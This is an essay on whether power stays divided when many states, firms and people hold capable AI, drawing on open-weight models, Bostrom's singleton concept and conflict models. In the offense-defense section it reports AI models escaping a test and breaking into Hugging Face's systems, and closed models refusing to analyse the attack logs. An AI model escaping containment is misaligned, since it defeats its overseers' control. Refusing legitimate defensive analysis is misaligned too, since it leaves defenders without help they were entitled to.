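# The stability of a world in which many actors hold capable AI

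## Who holds capable AI, and why the balance might not last

For more than a decade, writers on AI and politics have disagreed about how power will be distributed when many parties can run capable AI. Some expect wide access to stop any one state or company from dominating the rest. Others expect it to lead to catastrophe, or to a single winner anyway. Much of the debate's vocabulary took shape in 2014, when little capable AI existed. As of late 2026, anyone with a decent internet connection can download models that are a few months behind the world's best.

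### What a download gives, and what it leaves out

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the software turns an input into an output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access to the models. The seller of such a closed model can read a customer's requests, refuse them or end the service. Other developers, many of the leading ones Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

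Kostanyan (2026), in *Open-weight AI*, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. He has an interest in the question, since he works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, but the comparison holds up. In the summer of 2026, a brief ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Such an order could not switch off an open model already stored on a server in Jakarta. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the point that even the developer loses control of the weights once they are public.

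An owner can also alter the model, usually by training it further on data it chooses. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Anyone who downloads a large open model still needs many chips to run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a composite index of benchmark scores. The best model that fits on a single server is ten points behind the best closed one, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is twenty-three points behind. So a company with a data centre can run more capable open models than a person with one good processor, even though both can download the same files.

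The training data and the recipe are usually missing as well. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit institute, does publish training data along with its weights, and a Swiss public consortium has done the same for a national model. But a party that relies on ordinary downloads can use and modify the current model without being able to build the next one. It depends on some developer choosing to keep publishing, which matters a good deal for whether open weights can keep power divided over time.

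### The holders

A holder is any state, firm, group or person able to run a capable AI model for its own purposes. Holders otherwise have very little in common.

The United States and China have far more AI computing capacity than any other state. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the capacity of the large chip installations that train and run models) at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to gain an edge in some part of the supply chain and to depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal is unsure whether these hopes are realistic.

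The companies that build frontier models hold some power of their own. In the United States, they understand the technology better than the officials who regulate them, and nobody has settled who commands whom. Segal recounts how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, on his account, the Communist Party is clearly in command. Counting holders by country therefore hides the possibility that the United States is several holders with different interests, while China is closer to being one.

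Firms that build no frontier models also hold capable AI. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Private citizens can hold models too. Drawing on his work training activists with the Human Rights Foundation, Gladstein (2026) argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that a dissident who plans a protest with an open model on her own laptop avoids the record a closed model would leave with its company, which a government could demand or steal. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the personal assistants that activists need.

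Gladstein counts it as a virtue that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model. That freedom extends to ransomware gangs and militant groups, and there is no obvious way to exclude them while preserving it for everyone else.

### How far the models have spread

Counts of public AI models are large but rather unreliable. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, but most are hardly used. About 85.6 percent have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of all downloads.

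Alibaba claims the largest share, with more than 460 open models and over 3 billion downloads in six months. Rai compares this with 2026 figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models: 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure comes from a different source and deserves some suspicion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.2 billion downloads in total for 851,000 Hugging Face models from June 2020 to August 2025, less than Alibaba claims for one family of models in half a year. Downloads have surely grown since, and Alibaba may be counting other sites. Still, the company also claims more than 300,000 derivatives (models that others have built on Qwen), while Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About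 Compute Markets* that a Hugging Face download is only a request for a file, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night can add to the total each time.

Figures on use would be better evidence, but they support different conclusions. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to a choice of models. According to the congressional report that Uren discusses, 60 percent of American token requests there in August 2026 (tokens are the fragments of text that models process) went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Yet Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American enterprises' use of language models through paid interfaces in production. Presumably OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while big companies sign contracts. OpenRouter's records also exclude any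 model that a company runs on its own machines. In July 2026, Mozilla put open models at about a third of real-world use and 4 percent of revenue. Good models are now very widely held, but most of the revenue still goes to a few companies.

### Multipolar world, singleton, decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the terms for discussing where this might lead, chiefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), describe as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This standard is demanding and changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have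 conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Domination may also take far more than the power to destroy. A state that can ruin every rival does not have a decisive strategic advantage if those rivals can ruin it in return.

A singleton is a single decision-maker at the top level of the world that no rival can effectively oppose. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says it can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and only kept the peace. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several holders have enough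 power that none can dictate to all the others.

A decisive strategic advantage is different from the singleton it could produce. A holder could have the advantage and decline to use it, and states could form a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having had it. Grace adds that an AI program might be so capable that all its running copies together outperform humanity, yet still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage because the copies work for different owners. This possibility is directly relevant to open weights.

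### Two expectations

Advocates of openness hope that if everyone has the same AI powers, no small group will have superpowers. Elon Musk made this argument in 2015 when he explained why he had helped to found OpenAI, saying the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom (2017), who quotes Musk in a paper on the strategic implications of openness, accepts part of this reasoning. Bostrom argues that sharing algorithms leaves computing power and data as the main differences between developers, so more of them can work near the frontier and one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits.

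This side also has some historical support. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's notes, argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. But today's leading developers are far larger than the team he imagined, so they would need a smaller jump.

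Some critics accept that openness keeps power divided, but think the division itself is the danger. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. With many independent actors, somebody eventually releases it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in war or out of apocalyptic conviction. Suppose each of 1,000 holders independently has a one in a thousand chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. This argument assumes that defence stays expensive, which an advocate of openness would deny. Kostanyan points to an incident in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, and the defenders relied on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is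 only one case, but it shows wide access helping a defender.

According to AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?*, narrow control of AI raises the risk of misuse by the few who control it, just as wide access raises the risk of misuse by members of the public.

Other critics doubt that openness keeps power divided. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computing power has the advantage, and Bostrom expects influence to follow existing wealth and power more closely. He also describes a case in which owning the most computing power would matter less. If computing power is already plentiful and one last insight sets off rapid self-improvement, a small group could combine that insight with the openly shared ideas and take all the power. Segal worries that AI which speeds up AI development could widen the gap between leaders and followers until the followers can never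 catch up. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not in the long run, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nation states and beyond. However, such a long trend is weak evidence about whether any particular technology will produce a singleton.

The two criticisms are partly in tension. If any small group can do ruinous damage, a would-be ruler will have great trouble ruling, at least until it can disarm everybody else. Evidence that attacks require few resources therefore supports the fear of disaster more directly than the fear of a single winner.

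Several mechanisms could determine whether the balance lasts, and they do not all favour the same outcome. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Decisiveness is how much a given advantage in force increases a party's share of what is being fought over. A head start of a few months may be harmless, or it may be long enough to disable every rival. If AI helps to build better AI, growth compounds and a small lead becomes a large one. Copying narrows the lead, because followers gain the leader's capabilities through release, imitation, leaks and theft. Economies of scale favour whoever owns the most chips and electricity, even when model weights are free. Weaker holders can form a coalition against a leader, although the coalition may itself take over. Deterrence may restrain a leader who fears retaliation, but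 a rival who expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war now. Power may also concentrate inside each state or company, in a few people or in the AI systems themselves, while the number of rival powers stays the same.

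## What "stable" can mean when many actors hold AI

A balance of power can last in one sense and fail in another. People who argue about open weights often call a world of many holders stable or unstable without specifying the sense, and they mean at least five different things:

- Non-domination: no holder, and no group of holders acting as one, can dictate to all the others.
- Survival: every major holder that was independent at the start of a period is still independent at the end.
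- Peace: no major holders fight a war large enough to threaten the existence of any of them.
- Recovery: after a shock, such as one holder's sudden breakthrough, the shares of power move back towards what they were.
- Popular control: the people who live under each power can still restrain or replace those who rule them.

If "stable" means that the actors holding AI survive and stay at peace, it has to refer only to major holders. Millions of people and firms can run a capable model, and the bankruptcy of one software firm would not make the world unstable.

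### Non-domination, survival and peace

These three come from the study of relations between states, where writers have often conflated them. Deutsch and Singer's *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) defines the stability of an international system as the probability that the system keeps its basic character, that no one country comes to dominate it, that "most of its members continue to survive", and that they avoid a large-scale war. It defines a single nation's stability more narrowly, as the probability that the nation stays independent and keeps its territory without much risk of a war for survival. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) sets a weaker standard for systems. A system could be at war most of the time and still be stable, as long as it stays anarchic, meaning that no government stands above the states, and the number of great powers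 does not change in any important way.

The word "most" in Deutsch and Singer's definition would have been little comfort to Poland. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a slice of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, then one of the largest states in Europe. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what remained. The partitions were themselves a kind of balancing. Each power took land partly so that the others' gains would not leave it behind, and sharing out Poland spared them a war with one another. No state came to dominate Europe as a result, and most of the system's members survived. (The wars with revolutionary France, which began in 1792, had other causes.)

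In a book that rebuilds balance-of-power theory with game theory, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) call a system stable when no state faces the possibility of losing its sovereignty. The Europe in which Poland lost its sovereignty was not stable by this definition. A balance among strong states may protect them without protecting weaker ones. In a related paper, *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook ask whether competition among self-interested states can keep every state's sovereignty secure with no outside authority to enforce agreements. The answer depends on which coalitions can form and win.

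Ordeshook and colleagues separate this from what they call resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies are more vigorous than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, an article on simulating such systems, paraphrases resource stability as a condition in which every state can guarantee both its existence and its current level of resources. Under either wording, a state can lose nothing to conquest and still fall far behind a neighbour that grows faster. That gap was tolerable when economies grew by a few percent a year, but it is more serious for AI, where a holder might become dominant through research alone, without taking chips from anyone.

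### Recovery after a shock

The idea of recovery is older than the Cold War debate. Lewis Fry Richardson, who began to write down arms races as equations in the 1930s, thought of stability as a tendency to return to equilibrium. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020), in *Stabilność systemu międzynarodowego*, a Polish review of theories of stability, gives his basic model for two hostile states with arms levels x and y:

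dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's arsenal grows. This rate rises with the rival's arsenal (weighted by k or l), falls with the burden of the state's own arsenal (weighted by α or β), and includes a constant for standing grievances (g or h).

If the two states are alike, then k = l, α = β and g = h. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d(x − y)/dt = −(k + α)(x − y), so any gap between the two arsenals shrinks. Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + 2g, so if fear of the rival outweighs the burden of cost (k greater than α), the total grows without limit. The two states stay level while both arm faster and faster. According to Krzyżanowska-Skowronek, Richardson associated stability with peace, but a system can repeatedly recover its balance of power and still end in war.

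The model also gives a rough idea of when recovery would fail. An arsenal of tanks costs its owner money, which is why α carries a minus sign. If a stock of AI capability helps its owner build more, the sign flips. With a as the strength of that effect, the gap changes at the rate (a − k)(x − y), and it widens whenever a is larger than k. Whether AI research behaves like this is a disputed empirical question.

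Recovery also does not require that actors start out equal. If a shock narrowed the large American lead over China in computing power for a year, a system with strong recovery would restore that lead.

### The people inside each power

Every sense of "stable" so far treats a power as a single thing, but a person who lives in one may reasonably care more about how it treats her. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), Orwell expected the bomb to leave two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another and each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy. Because the weapon was so expensive, he thought it would strengthen rulers against their subjects as well as against small countries. He feared "an epoch as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". His forecast was half right at best, since several nuclear powers stayed democracies, but he saw that powers can be in balance with one another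 while the people inside them are completely subjugated.

Theorists of international relations would not usually count popular control as a kind of stability. It belongs on the list because many arguments for spreading AI widely are really arguments for popular control, and because it too can last or fail to last. Whether an arrangement will last is a separate question from whether it is good. Orwell credits the musket, which was cheap and simple to make, with making the American and French revolutions possible. Those revolutions were failures of stability, but few people now wish that the old order had recovered. Bostrom's democratic world republic would not meet the standard of non-domination, at least for a state that wanted to leave, but many people would still prefer it to five tyrannies in a stable balance of power.

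### Two powers or many

Waltz disagreed with Deutsch and Singer about how many great powers lead to the least war. In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman reconstructs both arguments before testing them.

Waltz took the Cold War as his example. Each superpower could have struck back after a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack the other. Each was also strong enough to restrain its own camp, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz also argued that two powers know whom to watch, whereas with more powers, governments divide their attention and miscalculate. According to Krzyżanowska-Skowronek's summary, his 1979 book adds that when there are only two main powers, each makes up for an imbalance mostly by building its own strength and relies much less on manoeuvring abroad.

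Deutsch and Singer took the opposite view, that a system with more powers is more stable because each state has more possible partners. With only two powers, every dispute is between the same pair. Five powers form ten pairs, and a state's opponent on trade may be its ally on a border, so hostility is less likely to become entrenched. A threatened state also has more places to look for help. Deutsch and Singer also argued that having many rivals divides a government's attention, leaving less for an arms race with any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a state must devote a fifth of its foreign attention to a rival before the two slide towards war. If there are two powers, each gives the other all of its attention. If there are seven, an even split leaves about 17 percent for each rival, which is below the threshold.

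But attention is rarely split evenly. Germany in 1914, for example, concentrated on Russia. The argument also depends on attention being scarce. A government that can run thousands of copies of an AI analyst might watch every rival closely at once, which would weaken Deutsch and Singer's mechanism and perhaps ease Waltz's worry about miscalculation.

Wayman noticed that "bipolar" had two meanings. Two powers may hold most of the capability, or friendships and enmities may sort states into two camps, and either can happen without the other. The Second World War had two camps but several powers that needed each other's help. By the early 1970s there were still two superpowers, but their camps had begun to loosen. Using data on wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965, he found that wars were smaller in both centuries when capability was concentrated in two powers. Two tight camps were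 associated with more war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. He explained the difference in the size of wars by arguing that a self-sufficient power can abandon a reckless ally. Germany felt unable to abandon Austria-Hungary in 1914, so it backed its ally against Serbia and the quarrel spread across Europe.

These are correlations over a century and a half in which the number of great powers was always small. The strongest example of two-power peace, the Cold War, is a single case, and the superpowers acquired nuclear weapons at about the time they became superpowers, so it is hard to say whether the weapons or the two-power balance kept the peace. Still, Wayman's distinction fits the present fairly well. Two states hold most of the computing power, unequally, while the camps around them are loose: American companies run Chinese open models, and Europe, India and the Gulf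 states hope to depend less on either side. If his twentieth-century pattern carried over to AI, which is very uncertain, this would be one of the better combinations. But loose ties could also do harm. Wayman points out that a threatened party may inflame a second dispute to split its opponents, as the Soviet Union did by arming Arab states against Israel.

### Some hard cases

The table applies the five senses to the partitions and to four other cases, three of them imaginary.

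| Case | Non-domination | Survival | Peace | Recovery | Popular control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitions of Poland, 1772–1795 | Yes | No | Among the partitioning powers | Roughly, among those powers | Mostly no |
| Cold War | Yes | Until 1991 | Between the superpowers | Yes, for nuclear arms | In some states |
| Permanent war without a winner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cartel of three AI firms | Doubtful | For its members | Yes | While the deal holds | Weak |
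| Five dictatorships in balance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Cold War has a reputation for stability. International Policy Digest quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who wrote in 1986 that it had produced the century's "longest period of stability in relations among the great powers". As E-International Relations observes, Gaddis was describing the system, not an absence of violence. Koreans and Vietnamese died in enormous numbers during these years. The balance of power recovered, in a sense, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and ended the American monopoly after four years. In 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved without a great-power war, which left the United States far ahead.

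The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Deutsch and Singer defined stability as a probability, so an unstable system can still avoid war by luck. If the risk of a nuclear war had been 2 percent every year, the chance of forty-five years without one would still have been about 40 percent.

In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three super-states fight a permanent war in which none can conquer another. That world is extremely stable if stability means only that the same powers survive. AI could produce a similar war, in which actors with capable AI attack each other's networks every day and never win. This might be tolerable or ruinous, depending on what the attacks hit.

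A cartel is harder to classify. If three firms owned all the best models, agreed never to publish weights, fixed prices and bought up any newcomer, no firm would dictate to the other two. But everyone else would face a single set of terms, and if the agreement covered enough of what matters and no outsider could resist it, the three together would start to look like Bostrom's singleton, which does not have to be a single organisation. Non-domination therefore depends on how many actors decide independently, which may be fewer than the number of firms. Market concentration alone does not show collusion, so the large share of American enterprise use held by three providers is not evidence of a cartel. Open models are also one of the things that would make collusion hard to sustain.

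The world of five dictatorships passes every test except popular control. Anyone who defends wide access to AI because it preserves several powers has to accept that this world would satisfy their argument.

### Ten years and a hundred

These judgements mean little without a time period. If a balance has a 2 percent chance of collapsing into domination each year, it has an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a hundred. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether to call it stable or doomed, because they have different periods in mind.

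What happens after the collapse matters as much. If a dominant power had an 8 percent chance of breaking up each year, the world would alternate between balance and domination, spending about 80 percent of its time in balance over the long run. If domination were permanent, the same 2 percent annual risk would eventually end the balance for good. Many writers on AI are so anxious about a single winner because a would-be ruler may have to succeed only once to end a balance that has to hold every year.

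*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", on which the first actor to build superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and so make its own dominance permanent. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forecasting essay, similarly argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage one after another, because the first would use it to entrench itself. Past empires offer little support for such permanence, since they fell to foreign enemies, revolts and quarrels over succession. An AI-equipped ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies and might be able to suppress revolts, but quarrels over succession could remain a threat. Amadori and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether a state that won the race could stay stable internally. It seems about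 right to call domination possibly irreversible, and that possibility is enough to give the risk a lot of weight.

The asymmetry is only partial. Some other failures can also be permanent, such as a war or an engineered disease that leaves nobody to rebuild. A lost state can return, as Poland did in 1918 after 123 years. A balance can also be hard to escape. Orwell thought that only slow demographic change could upset the one he described.

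A constant yearly risk is also an assumption. If the 2 percent risk halved every decade, because holders learned to watch one another or built better defences, the balance would have roughly a two-thirds chance of lasting forever. Deutsch and Singer's model, by contrast, implied that even systems of many powers eventually destroy themselves, though more slowly than a tight two-power system. They still valued the delay, because it might give people time to find a more dependable basis for order.

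*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts an outcome as multipolar only if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage until at least the end of this century. It gives that outcome a probability of about 25 percent, compared with 17 percent for a single dominant nation and 58 percent for existential catastrophe. These are one writer's guesses, and the categories are debatable. In one of the multipolar stories, the nuclear states move all frontier AI development into a single complex and build one superintelligence that serves all their governments. No nation dominates, but the superintelligence and its joint owners seem to be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Citizens' wishes would count only as far as their governments chose to pass them on.

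### What each side of the open-weights debate is defending

Musk's case for wide access was about non-domination. Gladstein's dissident with a model on her laptop needs popular control, and needs it as much in a world with five balanced powers as in a world with only one. The smaller states that hope to rely less on Washington and Beijing care about independence, which is closer to survival. Open models serve these aims to different degrees. A model on a laptop may keep one activist's plans out of a company's records but do almost nothing to restrain a government with a hundred thousand chips.

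Bostrom's cheap and deadly microorganism fits none of the five senses exactly, because international relations theorists had states in mind and a pathogen released by one angry person is not a war. Peace and survival come nearest, if peace includes freedom from any attack on the scale of a major war. Orwell saw the same trade-off between popular control and the risk of mass destruction. He wrote that a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, or it might have plunged the world back into barbarism. An advocate of wide access can therefore be right about popular control while a critic is right about mass destruction.

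Critics who still expect a single winner doubt that power would become divided again after one actor pulled ahead. In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Download counts from 2026 are weak evidence against this, because they measure who holds models before any such shock. Evidence that followers keep closing the gap after each new advance would be much more direct. But showing that open release fails to keep power divided over a hundred years would not be enough to justify restricting it. Restriction can also fail, and it starts with fewer holders of the best models, so less may have to go wrong before one of them dominates.

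## Offense, defense and how much superior force decides

Most discussions of the offense-defense balance go back to Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which tries to explain why governments that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race or a war. One government buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive, feels less safe and buys weapons too, which leaves the first government feeling less safe than when it started.

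How far an arms race goes depends on how much it costs to offset a rival's spending. Suppose a state spends an extra 100 million dollars on its army, and its neighbour needs only 50 cents to offset each dollar. The neighbour spends 50 million, the first state responds with 25 million, and the race soon ends. If offsetting a dollar takes 1.50 dollars, the responses are 150 million, 225 million and 338 million, and they keep growing until one state runs out of money or attacks. Jervis also thought that when attackers have the advantage, states are more tempted to strike a threatening neighbour first, because defending against it costs so much.

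Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that Jervis grouped two things together: how far a dollar spent on attack goes against a dollar spent on defence, and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers compare only the costs, because a side may gain a lot by moving first even where defence is cheap. For example, if two equal air forces park their planes in the open, each could hold off the other once its planes were in the air, but whichever bombs first would destroy the other's planes on the ground.

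The dilemma is milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a government can then protect itself, for example by building a fortress, without frightening anyone. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes a dispute over how much this helps. Defensive realists, who think states mostly seek security, hope to infer a rival's intentions from the forces it chooses. Offensive realists, who think states seek power whenever they can get it, reply that an aggressor has reason to hide its plans. Defensive realists could infer little from a rival's AI, because a model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in a rival's, and the data centre looks the same from the outside in either case.

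Some theorists also doubt that an advantage for attackers always makes the world worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defenders have a large advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to keep the peace. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. The states do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. If this is right, a technology that gradually strengthens defence could do harm before it does good. However, the model only covers what the two states spend and lose. It leaves out the possibility that a quick war with little damage ends in permanent rule by the winner, which could be the worst outcome of all.

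### Can anyone measure the balance?

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, respond to two common complaints: that the theory has no agreed definition of the balance, and that nobody can measure it. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An attacker that must spend 30 billion dollars to beat 10 billion dollars of defences faces a ratio of 3 to 1. (A ratio below 1 to 1 would be very unusual in land war, so when theorists say that attackers have the advantage they usually mean that conquest is easier than normal.)

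Critics doubt that weapons technology determines this ratio. The political scientist Keir Lieber examined railways, new artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that technology rarely shaped war as clearly as the theory requires. Stephen Biddle, who studies military operations, argues that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Machine guns and barbed wire had stopped almost every attack on the Western Front for three years when German troops broke through British lines in March 1918, and tactics had changed much more than technology in that time.

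A defender of the offense-defense balance could answer that it describes what competent forces would achieve, and that incompetence needs a separate explanation. That is reasonable, but it makes the balance hard to observe, because nobody knows in advance what competent use of a new weapon looks like. In 1914, for example, European governments wrongly expected short wars of movement. The same problem applies to AI, where both the technology and the tactics are new.

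The concept is more useful for narrow questions. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of *an* offense-defense balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. For example, we can ask how much effort an attacker needs to find an unknown flaw in a certain operating system, compared with the effort a defender needs to find and fix it first. Nobody can say whether AI favours attackers in general, just as nobody could say whether chemistry does.

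### Decisiveness

Even a perfect measure of the offense-defense balance would omit an important factor, how much the winner gets. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) models this with contestants who can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer calls this anarchy, and the term covers much more than relations between states. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over harems.

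Anarchy in this sense can be orderly and last. It can also break down into a hierarchy, with somebody in charge, or into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to anything. Fish in the open sea, for example, do not try to defend territory because their food moves around so much.

Each contestant divides its resources between production and fighting. If A puts in fighting effort F_A and B puts in F_B, then A gets this share of what they are fighting over:

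A's share = F_A^m / (F_A^m + F_B^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is. If m is 1, each side's share is proportional to its force, so a side with twice the force of its rival gets two thirds. The same advantage gets it 80 percent if m is 2, and about 59 percent if m is 0.5. Fights between elephant seals have a high m, since a bull slightly stronger than his rivals can keep a whole harem. The Western Front in 1916 had a low m, because enormous numbers of extra shells and men moved the line only a few miles.

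A conflict can favour defenders and still be very decisive. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's force to gain any ground, but takes the whole country once it has that much. Border raids can be the reverse, easy to carry out and hard to stop, but with little to gain from each. Whether power will stay divided therefore depends on how decisive superior force is, as well as on how hard it is to attack.

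### From a small lead to everything

A simplified case shows why m matters so much. Suppose A and B always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and whatever share each wins becomes its resources for the next round. Let r be A's resources divided by B's. Because both spend the same fraction, the ratio of their forces is also r. Dividing A's share by B's then gives the new ratio of resources:

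new r = r^m

After n rounds, the ratio is the original r raised to the power m^n. If m is greater than 1, this exponent grows without limit, and if m is less than 1 it shrinks towards zero, which brings r back to 1. Here is what happens to A's share when it starts with 60 percent:

| Decisiveness | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |
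| m = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| m = 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 51% |

So equality is stable, meaning it recovers after a shock, only when m is below 1. At 1, a lead neither grows nor shrinks. Above 1, two perfectly equal sides could in theory stay equal, but any lead grows. At m = 2, a split of 51 to 49 gives the leader more than 99 percent after seven rounds.

The leader does not need a majority at the start. Suppose one holder has 24 percent of the resources, four others have 19 percent each, and m is again 2. If the four never combine against the leader, its share rises to 29, 39, 62 and then 91 percent.

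If the two sides fight over only a tenth of their resources in each round, A goes from 60 to about 61 percent in the first round instead of 69. The process is much slower, but it has the same direction and the same threshold at m = 1. The slower pace matters a great deal in practice because it gives others time to react. The model has no fixed length for a round, which could be a week or a generation.

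### Unequal effort and the minimum income

The assumption that both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting is often wrong. In their survey of the economics of conflict, Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss cases in which the less productive party ends up with the larger share. A party that is bad at producing things gives up little when it moves effort into fighting, so it fights more. This works against the leader if the leader is also the most productive party, as the leading AI developers presumably are.

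Unequal effort also changes where the contest settles. Suppose A devotes k times as large a fraction of its resources to fighting as B does. The ratio then changes to (kr)^m each round, and if m is below 1 it settles at:

r = k^(m/(1−m))

With k = 1.5, A ends up with 60 percent when m = 0.5, 84 percent when m = 0.8, and about 97 percent when m = 0.9. So when m is just below 1, the conflict is stable only in the sense that neither side disappears, and the side more willing to fight gets nearly everything.

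In Hirshleifer's own model, contestants choose how much to fight, and anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. Returns to fighting effort must diminish strongly, which means a sufficiently low m, and each contestant's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. The second condition can fail even when m is low. Suppose five holders share resources worth 100 equally, and each spends 40 percent of its 20 on fighting, which leaves 12 to live on. If each needs 15, the five cannot all last. If two give up and the other three divide everything equally, each has 20 left after spending the same share on fighting, which is enough. Heavy spending on fighting can therefore reduce the number of powers without a decisive victory. For AI, the minimum could be high if it includes the resources needed to keep up with the frontier.

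Very decisive conflicts might also leave two contenders instead of one. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* analyses a contest whose outcome depends on the difference between the contestants' efforts rather than their ratio. As the contest becomes more decisive, at least two contestants keep putting in heavy effort and the others eventually drop out. This result covers only a single contest, and one of the two still wins the prize. If the prize helps the winner in the next contest, only one contender might soon remain.

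*War and Conflict in Economics* (Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta, 2017) reviews the main economic models of war and finds that laboratory and field data often confirm their basic implications, but also raise important challenges to the usual way of modelling conflict. There is also no obvious way to estimate m for AI, and it surely differs from one kind of competition to another. On Mozilla's figures, open models earn very little revenue although they trail the best closed ones only slightly. This doesn't show that a small lead in quality captures nearly the whole market, because open models are free to download and cheap to rent, so they would earn little even if everyone used them. A war between states armed with AI could also have a completely different m from the market for models. The model is most useful for working out what a prediction assumes. Anyone who expects wide access to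 AI to keep power divided has to assume that conflicts will be indecisive, or that some other force, such as copying or coalitions, will pull the leader back faster than its victories push it forward.

### What happens when both sides invest more

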